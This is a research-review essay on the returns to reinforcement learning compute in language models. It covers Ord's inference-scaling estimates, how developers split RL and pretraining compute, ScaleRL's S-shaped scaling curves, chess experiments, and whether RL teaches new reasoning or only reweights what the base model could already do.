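Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers at a given length, and it can teach the model to make good use of longer answers. The second kind of improvement requires more compute each time someone uses the model.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two with data Epoch AI had collected on Anthropic's models. The reasoning model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Ord followed Epoch AI in assuming that its base model was the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, often called Sonnet 3.6.

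Ord fits a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at several answer lengths. At the length of the base model's answers, this line is slightly above the base model's score. Ord attributes that gap to reinforcement learning alone, and the further rise along the line to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
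| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's on the MATH problems, and more than ten times as many on the science questions. If Anthropic also improved the base model between the two releases, some of the gain at equal length would come from that, and the share due to longer answers would be even higher.

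Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg had earlier attributed about half of the improvement to training and half to reasoning tokens, because Sonnet 3.7 beat its base model even with its thinking mode off. But they acknowledged that its answers with thinking off were still about twice as long as the base model's. Ord's method corrects for this difference in length.

The evidence covers only one pair of models. The mock AIME result also depends on fitting a straight line near 0%, where scores must flatten out. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the gain from longer answers was still larger.

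Reinforcement learning made the longer answers useful, so the split also doesn't mean that the model could have had most of the improvement without it. A commenter on Ord's essay on the forum LessWrong objected that the main purpose of reinforcement learning is to raise the level at which extra thinking stops helping. An early model would not match Grok 4 just by thinking 100 times as long.

Ord agreed that training makes longer chains of thought useful, but replied that developers still have to pay for those chains in every answer. The exchange rate between training and inference therefore applies only while the weaker model still improves by thinking longer; after that, more inference compute cannot replace the training.

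### Why a poor slope was cheap at first

Scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile despite its slope because developers began with so little of it. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 units, raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.10, or by about 9%. Another tenfold increase, from 1 to 10 units, multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11.

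| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09× |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8× |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2× |

By Ord's rule, the extra training in each row of the table brings the same benefit as using about three times as many tokens per answer. In the first row, a developer gets this benefit by spending 9% more on training instead of tripling the cost of running the model.

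Ord estimates that the compute used for reinforcement learning had grown about a million-fold by November 2025, while total training compute had at most doubled. By Ord's rule, this growth was equivalent to the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Another million-fold increase would have to come almost entirely from larger training budgets. The first million-fold figure is somewhat arbitrary because growth from near zero depends on the starting point chosen.

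Composer 1.5 is an example of this effect. Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model. If post-training used only slightly more compute than pretraining, and most of it was reinforcement learning, then the previous model's reinforcement learning used about 5% as much compute as pretraining. The twentyfold increase would then have less than doubled the total, from about 1.05 to 2 times the pretraining compute.

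Scaling reinforcement learning further can still save compute after it has caught up with pretraining, if enough people use the model. Suppose a developer can reach a target score either by using ten times as much reinforcement learning compute or by making every answer three times as long. The longer answers add twice the model's present lifetime inference compute. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the extra training uses less compute than the longer answers when present lifetime inference compute is more than about 4.5% of total training compute. If it starts equal to pretraining compute, that threshold rises to 2.25 times total training compute.

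A heavily used model might meet that condition. But the developer has to find the chips and money for the larger training run before knowing how many people will use the model or whether the slope will hold.

### What share reinforcement learning takes now

Public figures for the compute used in reinforcement learning range from less than 0.01% of training compute to several times the compute used in pretraining. Much of this variation comes from developers counting different things.

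DeepSeek provides the best-documented early case. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining the model on which DeepSeek built R1. Based on that figure, Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, counts 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1, or about 5%. A year after the V3 report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported using more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and named too little post-training compute as one reason open models lagged behind proprietary ones on hard tasks.

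In July 2025, xAI showed a chart on which reinforcement learning and pretraining used about the same amount of compute for Grok 4. The highest figure from 2026 is for Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter review, reports that 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went into Cursor's own training, nearly six times the compute behind Kimi K2.5. But Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes continued pretraining, so the 85% isn't all reinforcement learning.

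| Model | Date | Compute relative to pretraining | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 5% | reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% | reinforcement learning, read off a chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | over 10% | all post-training, by cost |
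| Composer 1.5 | early 2026 | over 100% | all post-training |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | about 570% | everything Cursor added to the open model |

A good reasoning model doesn't necessarily need much reinforcement learning of its own. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took less than 1% as much compute as pretraining its base model, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 0.01%. Both had first been trained on reasoning generated by other companies' models, and these percentages don't include the compute used to train those models.

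Technical reports from smaller developers are hard to compare for a similar reason. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for the final reinforcement learning run and about 35,000 for continued pretraining. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours and all other stages combined took 327. Each team adapted an existing model and left out the compute used to pretrain it, so neither ratio shows how a frontier developer divides its compute.

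The unit also matters, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5–20% of a chip's maximum arithmetic speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports one cause in its larger model. The average attempt took about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384. Writing the attempts took 87% of a typical training step, and most of that time was spent waiting for the longest ones.

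The share in FLOPs is therefore smaller than the share in GPU-hours. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts during training, which averaged roughly 6,000 tokens, judging by how they lengthened over the run. That comes to about 32 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for pretraining. Including the extra FLOPs for generating the attempts, the share is only about 0.3%, and it would stay below 1% even if the attempts were twice as long. Developers pay for chip time, so the 3.75% share of GPU-hours is the better measure of cost, but the gap between the two shares suggests that using the chips more efficiently could reduce that cost.

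OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't published comparable figures for their main models. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported that the leading developers' spending on reinforcement learning was generally small compared with pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* later stated that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that OpenAI's gains over 18 months therefore came from post-training. That shows how much OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning, but not how much compute went into it. In November 2025, Ord guessed that the three companies' reinforcement learning compute had not quite matched their pretraining compute but was probably close.

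### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute could last only about another year. OpenAI had increased this compute tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. At that pace, it would soon equal the total compute of the largest training runs, and then it could grow only as fast as that total, about fourfold per year.

Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10^23 FLOPs, and that the largest training runs used more than 10^26. That is a gap of about 170 times, or 2.2 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase took three to five months, closing the gap would take 7 to 11 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written in January that every developer's spending on reinforcement learning was still small, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and then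 billions of dollars.

The forecast's starting point was probably too high. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 amounts to about 20% of pretraining, while the later figure is about 5% of GPU-hours. But because the growth was exponential, starting from 5% of pretraining compute adds only two or three months to the forecast.

The forecast that reinforcement learning compute would catch up with pretraining compute looks broadly right. Grok 4 appears to have reached parity within two months. Composer 1.5 exceeded it by early 2026, though relative to a base model that another developer may have trained with much less than frontier compute. DeepSeek moved more slowly, from about 5% of pretraining compute to above 10% in a year.

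It is harder to check whether growth then slowed to 4 times per year, because the leading developers don't publish a series of figures for this stage. Cursor's plans fit the idea that growth now has to come from larger total budgets. In May 2026, the company announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

Epoch AI also warned that growth could stall earlier if developers ran out of suitable problems, or if finding good training methods took too many experiments. But better data and algorithms could keep models improving after growth in compute slowed.

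### How to divide a training budget

A shallow slope doesn't mean that a developer should put all its compute into pretraining. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute P adds a points to the score, that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute R adds b points, and that the gains simply add up:

score = constant + a log10(P) + b log10(R)

A fixed compute budget is best divided so that an extra FLOP is equally useful in both stages, which requires a/P = b/R. Reinforcement learning's share of the total is then b/(a + b). By Ord's estimate, 100 times more pretraining is worth a million times more reinforcement learning, so b is one third of a. Reinforcement learning should therefore get 25% of all training compute, even with the slope that Ord calls "breathtakingly inefficient", because its first tenfold increases take so little compute.

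Shen and colleagues tested this division directly in chess. They took small models at different points in pretraining, trained each further with reinforcement learning, and looked for the best pass@1 at each total compute budget. For a 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute that went to reinforcement learning in the best results rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. Using a formula fitted to all the runs, they estimated that the best share was about 20% for a budget suited to a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for one suited to a 680-million-parameter model.

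These results are close to the 25% from Ord's slopes, though this is partly luck, since one set of numbers comes from chess and the other from very rough estimates for large language models. The assumption that the gains simply add up also didn't hold for the chess models. The more text a model was pretrained on, the more it gained from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and this slope rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The slope rose in the same way when the team trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, using between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

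This weakens the contrast between the two kinds of training. Extra pretraining improves the starting point and makes later reinforcement learning more productive, so the slope OpenAI measured on one base model may not hold for a better one. In the chess experiments, however, starting reinforcement learning too early wasted compute.

The best division of compute also depends on the goal. For pass@16, more pretraining often helped more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning may also rise and then fall as the total budget grows, as it does in the mathematical model of pretraining, supervised training and reinforcement learning in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026). In that model, pretraining always receives the largest share.

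If Ord's slopes held for Grok 4, xAI spent too much on reinforcement learning by giving it a 50% share, equal to pretraining. But xAI may have found a better slope, or it may have lacked enough good text to use more pretraining well. A company that starts from a model someone else has already paid to pretrain, as Cursor did, can reasonably spend far more on reinforcement learning than the original developer would.

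### How far the early slope can be trusted

Jean-Stanislas Denain challenged Ord's estimate in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). Denain considers the 10,000-fold rule an interesting observation that rests on too little data. The rule depends on slopes read from a few points on charts without axis numbers, and outsiders don't know the training details that can change such slopes.

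The relative labels in Ord's revised paper largely resolve the complaint about the axes, because the calculation only needed the hundredfold range. The labels don't give absolute amounts of compute or add data points, and all the training curves still come from one company and one mathematics competition. Ord argues that other leading companies can't be scaling much better, because their models perform about as well as OpenAI's. But companies could reach similar results with quite different amounts of reinforcement learning.

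Denain's objection about incentives is harder to answer. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, reinforcement learning was a small part of the total cost, so the company had little reason to make it efficient. Denain expects that developers have since improved the slope considerably, mainly through better and more varied training tasks, and cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Those experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3 did.

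Ord's data do include some early progress in methods, since OpenAI presumably improved its recipe between o1 and o3. Yet o3's training points continued roughly along o1's slope. This is evidence against rapid improvement in the first months, but it can't rule out rapid improvement after reinforcement learning became expensive. Denain adds that developers have since put much of their effort into fields beyond mathematics and programming, so even a perfect training curve for the AIME would miss some of the gains from the extra compute.

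The 10,000-fold rule thus describes o1 and o3 fairly well on competition mathematics, but there is little reason to treat it as a constant of reinforcement learning. The million-fold figure has even less support because it also depends on the older exchange rate between inference and pretraining, and doubling the slope would reduce it to a thousandfold.

Denain agrees with Ord that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, more inference compute often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning. Denain also suggests that Ord underestimates the returns to inference, because the charts mostly leave out methods such as sampling many answers and picking the best. When training enables a model to do entirely new tasks, it does so largely by making longer outputs useful, so users still pay for those outputs each time. Denain replies that the price of any given level of capability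 falls quickly, so this expense may not last.

The small-base arithmetic doesn't depend on the slope. Even if reinforcement learning scaled as well as inference, a thousandfold increase from the point where it uses as much compute as pretraining would raise total training compute about 500 times. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 4 times per year, that would take about four and a half years, compared with a little over three years for a hundredfold increase in pretraining. With Ord's slope, the same improvement from reinforcement learning would take more than nine years, if such growth could continue for that long.

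Ord has also become somewhat less pessimistic about how much cheap scaling remained after GPT-5. In the original essay, Ord expected it to end after one more tenfold increase, while the revised paper allows for a tenfold or hundredfold increase. In the LessWrong discussion, Ord conceded that one sentence about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence sounded stronger than intended.

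## What do controlled experiments show about returns to reinforcement learning compute?

Ord's estimates rely on a few charts from one company. In a controlled experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time, record the compute, and check whether a curve fitted to the early part of a training run predicts the rest. Khatri and colleagues ran the largest such study, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare reinforcement learning methods. One run took 100,000 GPU-hours, as many as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, though on newer chips and with a much smaller model. They named their best recipe ScaleRL.

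### An S-shaped curve

Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 of these problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They then fitted the average pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, and R0 is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness.

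Suppose a model starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.61, so it can gain at most 0.41. With B = 1, it scores 0.20 + 0.41/2 = 0.405 at the midpoint. With ten times the midpoint compute it scores 0.20 + 0.41/1.1 = 0.573, and with a hundred times it scores 0.606. The first tenfold increase adds about 0.17 and the second about 0.03.

| Compute relative to the midpoint | Score if B = 1 | Score if B = 2 |
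|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.237 | 0.204 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.573 | 0.606 |
| 100 | 0.606 | 0.610 |

A lower Cmid moves the whole curve to the left, so the same gain takes less compute. A higher B makes the middle of the curve steeper, but the gains run out sooner. Going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes 81 times as much compute if B = 1 and 9 times as much if B = 2. The standard ScaleRL run had a B of 1.92. Neither change helps a model get past A, and Khatri and colleagues say in their slides for a 2026 conference that longer training can't fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

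The team tested the formula by fitting it to the first half of a run, then continuing the run. In the longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the actual scores followed the curve to 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same data, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 without the first 5,000 GPU-hours. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

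### Faster training and higher ceilings

Some choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included how to average the training signal over attempts of different lengths, how to scale the advantages, and whether to drop problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Another was PipelineRL, which cuts idle time by having some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the model.

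Numerical precision had a large effect on the ceiling. One program generates the attempts and another computes the updates, and both calculate the probability of each token. The update depends on the ratio between these probabilities, which can differ even with the same parameters because the programs round differently. Using 32-bit numbers for the network's final layer in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

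The ceiling also depended on the formula for the update. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, limits how far each update can change a token's probability, and its ceiling varied with the limit the team chose. Two newer formulas, CISPO and GSPO, reached much higher ceilings and were less sensitive to such settings.

These ceiling effects shrank once the team had combined the best choices into ScaleRL. When the team reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, all the ceilings came out about the same and only the efficiency differed. Even going back to lower precision hardly affected the 8-billion-parameter model, although it did hurt Scout, a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family. The early ceiling of 0.52 probably resulted from instabilities that several different fixes can reduce.

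These results are evidence against one version of the structural hypothesis. All the runs used the same right-or-wrong marks, so a limit of one bit per attempt can't explain why one recipe leveled off at 0.52 and another at 0.61. The results also mean that some early measurements of reinforcement learning may reflect faulty recipes. In the team's comparison, a recipe modeled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many attempts reached the length limit.

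### What it takes to raise the ceiling further

With the repairs in place, the team could still raise the ceiling by scaling up other parts of the setup.

| Setup | Midpoint, in GPU-hours | Steepness B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
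| Larger model (Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Larger batches and longer attempts each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model took more than four times as long to reach the midpoint. A developer who compared the setups after a short run would have picked one with a lower ceiling.

These later gains required much more compute with the same model, so this part of the evidence fits the structural hypothesis better. According to the fitted curves, the standard setup reaches about 0.60 after 16,000 GPU-hours, while the setup with larger batches reaches about 0.64 after 100,000, a gain of about 4 points for about six times the compute. Longer attempts may also increase the compute needed to run the finished model.

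Using the larger model, Scout, made the biggest difference. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, not counting the extra compute for pretraining Scout. The performance ceiling therefore seems to depend heavily on the model that reinforcement learning starts from.

ScaleRL's ceiling may also depend on the training problems, because the formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. One pass through the problems took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so the 16,000-hour runs went through them roughly ten times. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that repeating problems up to 25 times worked about as well as using new ones for the same total amount of training, while repeating them 100 times led to overfitting. So repetition alone probably doesn't explain the ceiling.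 But all the problems in that comparison came from one collection, and harder or more varied problems might still raise the ceiling.

Developers can also change how many attempts the model makes at each problem. Khatri and colleagues found that varying this number from 8 to 32 made little difference when the total batch size stayed the same. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number rises with the compute budget and then levels off. Khatri and colleagues consider it possible that the choice matters mainly in larger runs, in which case both results could be right.

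### Why a straight line may be part of an S-curve

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows no such leveling off for Muse Spark, a reasoning model released in April 2026. During reinforcement learning, the model's pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Its accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks it hadn't trained on. This is evidence from a commercial model that large-scale reinforcement learning can be stable and predictable.

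But a straight line doesn't imply that there is no ceiling. The slope of the S-curve at a score R, in gain per tenfold increase in compute, is

slope = 2.3 × B × (R − R0) × (A − R) / (A − R0).

In the example with B = 1, this gives a slope of 24 points at the midpoint. The slope is still 18 points a quarter and three quarters of the way up, at scores of about 0.30 and 0.51. Compute grows ninefold between those two scores, but the slope changes so little that ordinary measurement noise can easily hide the bend. The change is obvious near the top, where the slope is only 8 points at a score of 0.57.

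A slope read from a chart, including Ord's for o1, therefore depends on which part of the curve the chart covers. A shallow slope can mean that the method is poor, or only that the model already scores near the maximum on the test.

Comparing how well the formulas fit doesn't settle the question. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the two shapes nearly indistinguishable over the range of compute they fitted. At about twice that compute, one of their runs stayed close to the line while another leveled off.

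Another uncertainty is that Meta's horizontal axis counts steps, which can differ in how much compute they use. Meta penalized Muse Spark for long thinking, and on some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again. A line that is straight when plotted against steps could therefore bend when plotted against FLOPs.

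Tan, Geng and colleagues used a third formula, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the failure rate by the same proportion. If that proportion is a tenth, a failure rate of 40% falls to 36% after one tenfold increase and 32.4% after two. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The formula fitted very closely, and a version based on the smaller models predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Because the formula has no ceiling on the success rate below 100%, a good fit over a limited range is again little evidence of where progress stops.

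Larger models also learned faster in that study, but with diminishing returns:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Here k is the learning efficiency of a model with N parameters. It reaches half of its maximum, Kmax, when N equals N0. Efficiency improved little beyond 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one at equal compute, because a smaller model can take more training steps.

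In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues avoided the 100% limit on pass rates by using Elo ratings, the system used to compare chess players. They trained agents (not language models) on two video games and rated them by which agent scored higher on the same level. Each tenfold increase in compute raised ratings by about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, this means an agent trained with ten times the compute of another would beat it nearly 80% of the time.

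These ratings remained predictable at up to 100 times the compute, while the average game score did not. In one game, however, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws don't necessarily exist for every environment.

### How pretraining changes the returns

If the starting model matters so much, experiments need to vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together. Doing this with large language models is too expensive, so Shen and colleagues used chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. The models read and wrote moves using a vocabulary of only 81 tokens.

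Before reinforcement learning, the team taught the models to reason by listing possible continuations of the game and then choosing one. It then used GRPO to train them on puzzles with a single correct sequence of moves, with eight attempts per puzzle. An attempt earned a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

The main results come from 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning at four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. The team summarized them in one formula:

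score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C − log10 Cref)

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in human games it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the reinforcement learning compute. The function f gives the score at a fixed reference amount of compute, Cref, and g is the scaling slope.

Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher, and the rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning compute to −0.99 at the largest. Ten times as many pretraining tokens added nearly 2 points to the slope g, while ten times as many parameters added roughly 1 point or less.

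The ceiling also rose with better pretraining. Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to show where they would level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. All ten runs used the same model size and kind of feedback, so the 0.12 ceiling came from weak pretraining, not from a general limit of reinforcement learning.

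This explains why the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with the budget in these experiments. More pretraining improves a weak model's starting score, slope and ceiling, but the returns to pretraining later diminish. The exact share isn't critical, because scores hardly change near the best split.

Shen and colleagues kept the supervised stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning fixed. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, which also varies that stage, finds that better pretraining makes reinforcement learning a better use of the remaining compute. For a fixed level of pretraining, however, supervised training should get a larger share of the compute budget for the later stages as that budget grows.

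When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model and mathematics problems, versions with more pretraining again improved faster and reached higher scores. This makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to chess, but the repeat covered only one model size and one subject.

The experiments are also much smaller than frontier training runs. The largest used about 10^20 FLOPs for reinforcement learning, while Epoch AI's estimate for R1 is 6,000 times higher. Shen and colleagues fitted the formula without the 680-million-parameter runs and then used it to predict them. The typical error was 4.8 points, compared with less than 2 points for each of the smaller sizes. They recommend using their results to understand how the two stages interact, not to predict exact numbers for large language models.

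### Easy and hard puzzles

The average score doesn't show how results differed between puzzles. For each position, Shen and colleagues compared the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, the model usually gave the correct move the highest probability before training, and training raised that probability further.

Two other changes became more common on hard puzzles. Training sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already favored. Strengthening wrong moves wastes compute and helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved in most models even as pass@1 kept rising.

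Puzzle difficulty also affected the measured slopes. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models soon approached their limit, so their slopes looked shallow even though they were the strongest models. Shen and colleagues therefore measured slopes on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. They also left the hardest group out of the average scores because the models rarely solved any puzzles in it.

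After training, the models considered more alternatives and suggested better moves, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves. This limitation may be a problem for long tasks, although the reasoning format that the team taught the models may have contributed to it.

### Returns on unfamiliar problems

Most of these curves measure progress on problems much like the ones used in training. Khatri and colleagues tested their model on 1,000 problems held out of the training collection, which shows whether it can solve new problems of a familiar kind. The model also improved on the AIME. With small batches, however, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while scores on the held-out problems kept rising, so a developer who watched only the held-out problems would have overestimated the returns.

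Tan, Geng and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, from school problems to the AIME, but brought only marginal gains in programming and science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and programming together, performance in both followed predictable curves. The mathematics ceiling was 0.595, within the margin of error of the 0.610 ceiling for training on mathematics alone. The programming curve was much less steep, with a steepness parameter (B) of 1.09 compared with 2.05 for mathematics. Returns to compute therefore differed considerably between subjects even within a single run, so a slope measured on competition mathematics is a poor guide to how much the same compute would improve performance in other subjects.

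## Does training by trial and error teach new reasoning or reweight what the model had?

In most experiments so far, reinforcement learning has mainly made a language model better at finding solutions it could already produce. In a few experiments, trained models solved problems that the original model had failed to solve in more than a thousand attempts. Researchers use "elicitation" or "sharpening" for making existing solutions more likely, and "discovery" for learning to solve problems that were out of reach.

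Whether training teaches new reasoning or only reweights what the model had matters for efficiency. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and training raises that to 50%. Someone who can check the answers then needs an average of 2 attempts to get a solution, instead of 100. If training only reweights, this saving is all that the training compute achieves. Repeated sampling from the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) would find the same solutions, and no amount of training would let the model solve a problem that the base model can't. Such a low limit on what training can achieve would be a structural inefficiency.

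### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for elicitation is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their trained versions, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model, while the programming and visual tests used other models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

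A model given many attempts is also more likely to guess a correct answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems the base model rarely solved. The model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and 5 of 6 on the AIME. The pattern was the same in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

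Yue and colleagues also argued that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions, because it gave them a high average probability per token. This evidence is weaker because the test covered two AIME problems, and an average over thousands of tokens can hide a few decisive choices that the base model would rarely make.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small Qwen model whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They let the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's score to 18.4%, which is 90% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. The base model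 could evidently carry out most of the reasoning but often chose the wrong next step.

Even if training by trial and error only elicits reasoning the base model already had, it could do this much better. Yue and colleagues treated the base model's pass@256 as an upper limit and found that models trained with six algorithms had a pass@1 more than 40 points below it. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

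### Problems the base model never solved

By contrast, *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning increased the range of problems a model could solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Training on a large mixture of tasks makes it hard to tell where such gains come from, so Sun and colleagues ran a more controlled test.

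Researchers turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so the solutions couldn't have been in the pretraining data. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters failed all 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO made no progress because it had no successes to learn from. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, or roughly 350,000 attempts, fewer than 1% succeeded. The success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

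The base model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was very probably below 0.03%, and training raised it several thousandfold. But the model needed partial credit to get started, and partial credit provides more information than a right-or-wrong mark. Sun and colleagues also found that trained models handled harder versions and combinations of familiar tasks fairly well, but did poorly when a task required a different kind of solution. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy in most such cases.

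Both sides may be right about different tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* used very small models pretrained only on arithmetic stories with 2 to 10 operations, so their prior training was fully known. A solution counted only if every step was correct. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on stories with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on stories with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on stories of that length and on stories with 15 to 20. In a related experiment, reinforcement learning carried skills over to stories in a new setting only if at least about 1% of the pretraining data had used that setting.

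Training may therefore be able to move past the base model's limits. A model that has mastered problems requiring 12 operations will sometimes solve problems requiring 16, and the next round of training can build on those successes.

### Mixed results with 1,024 attempts

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, then sampled 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks. One of the six, BoxNet, is a set of planning puzzles in which the model must move colored boxes to their targets.

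| Benchmark | Model | pass@1, before and after | pass@1024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests | Qwen | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet | Qwen | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% |
| AIME 2024 | Gemma | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
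| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
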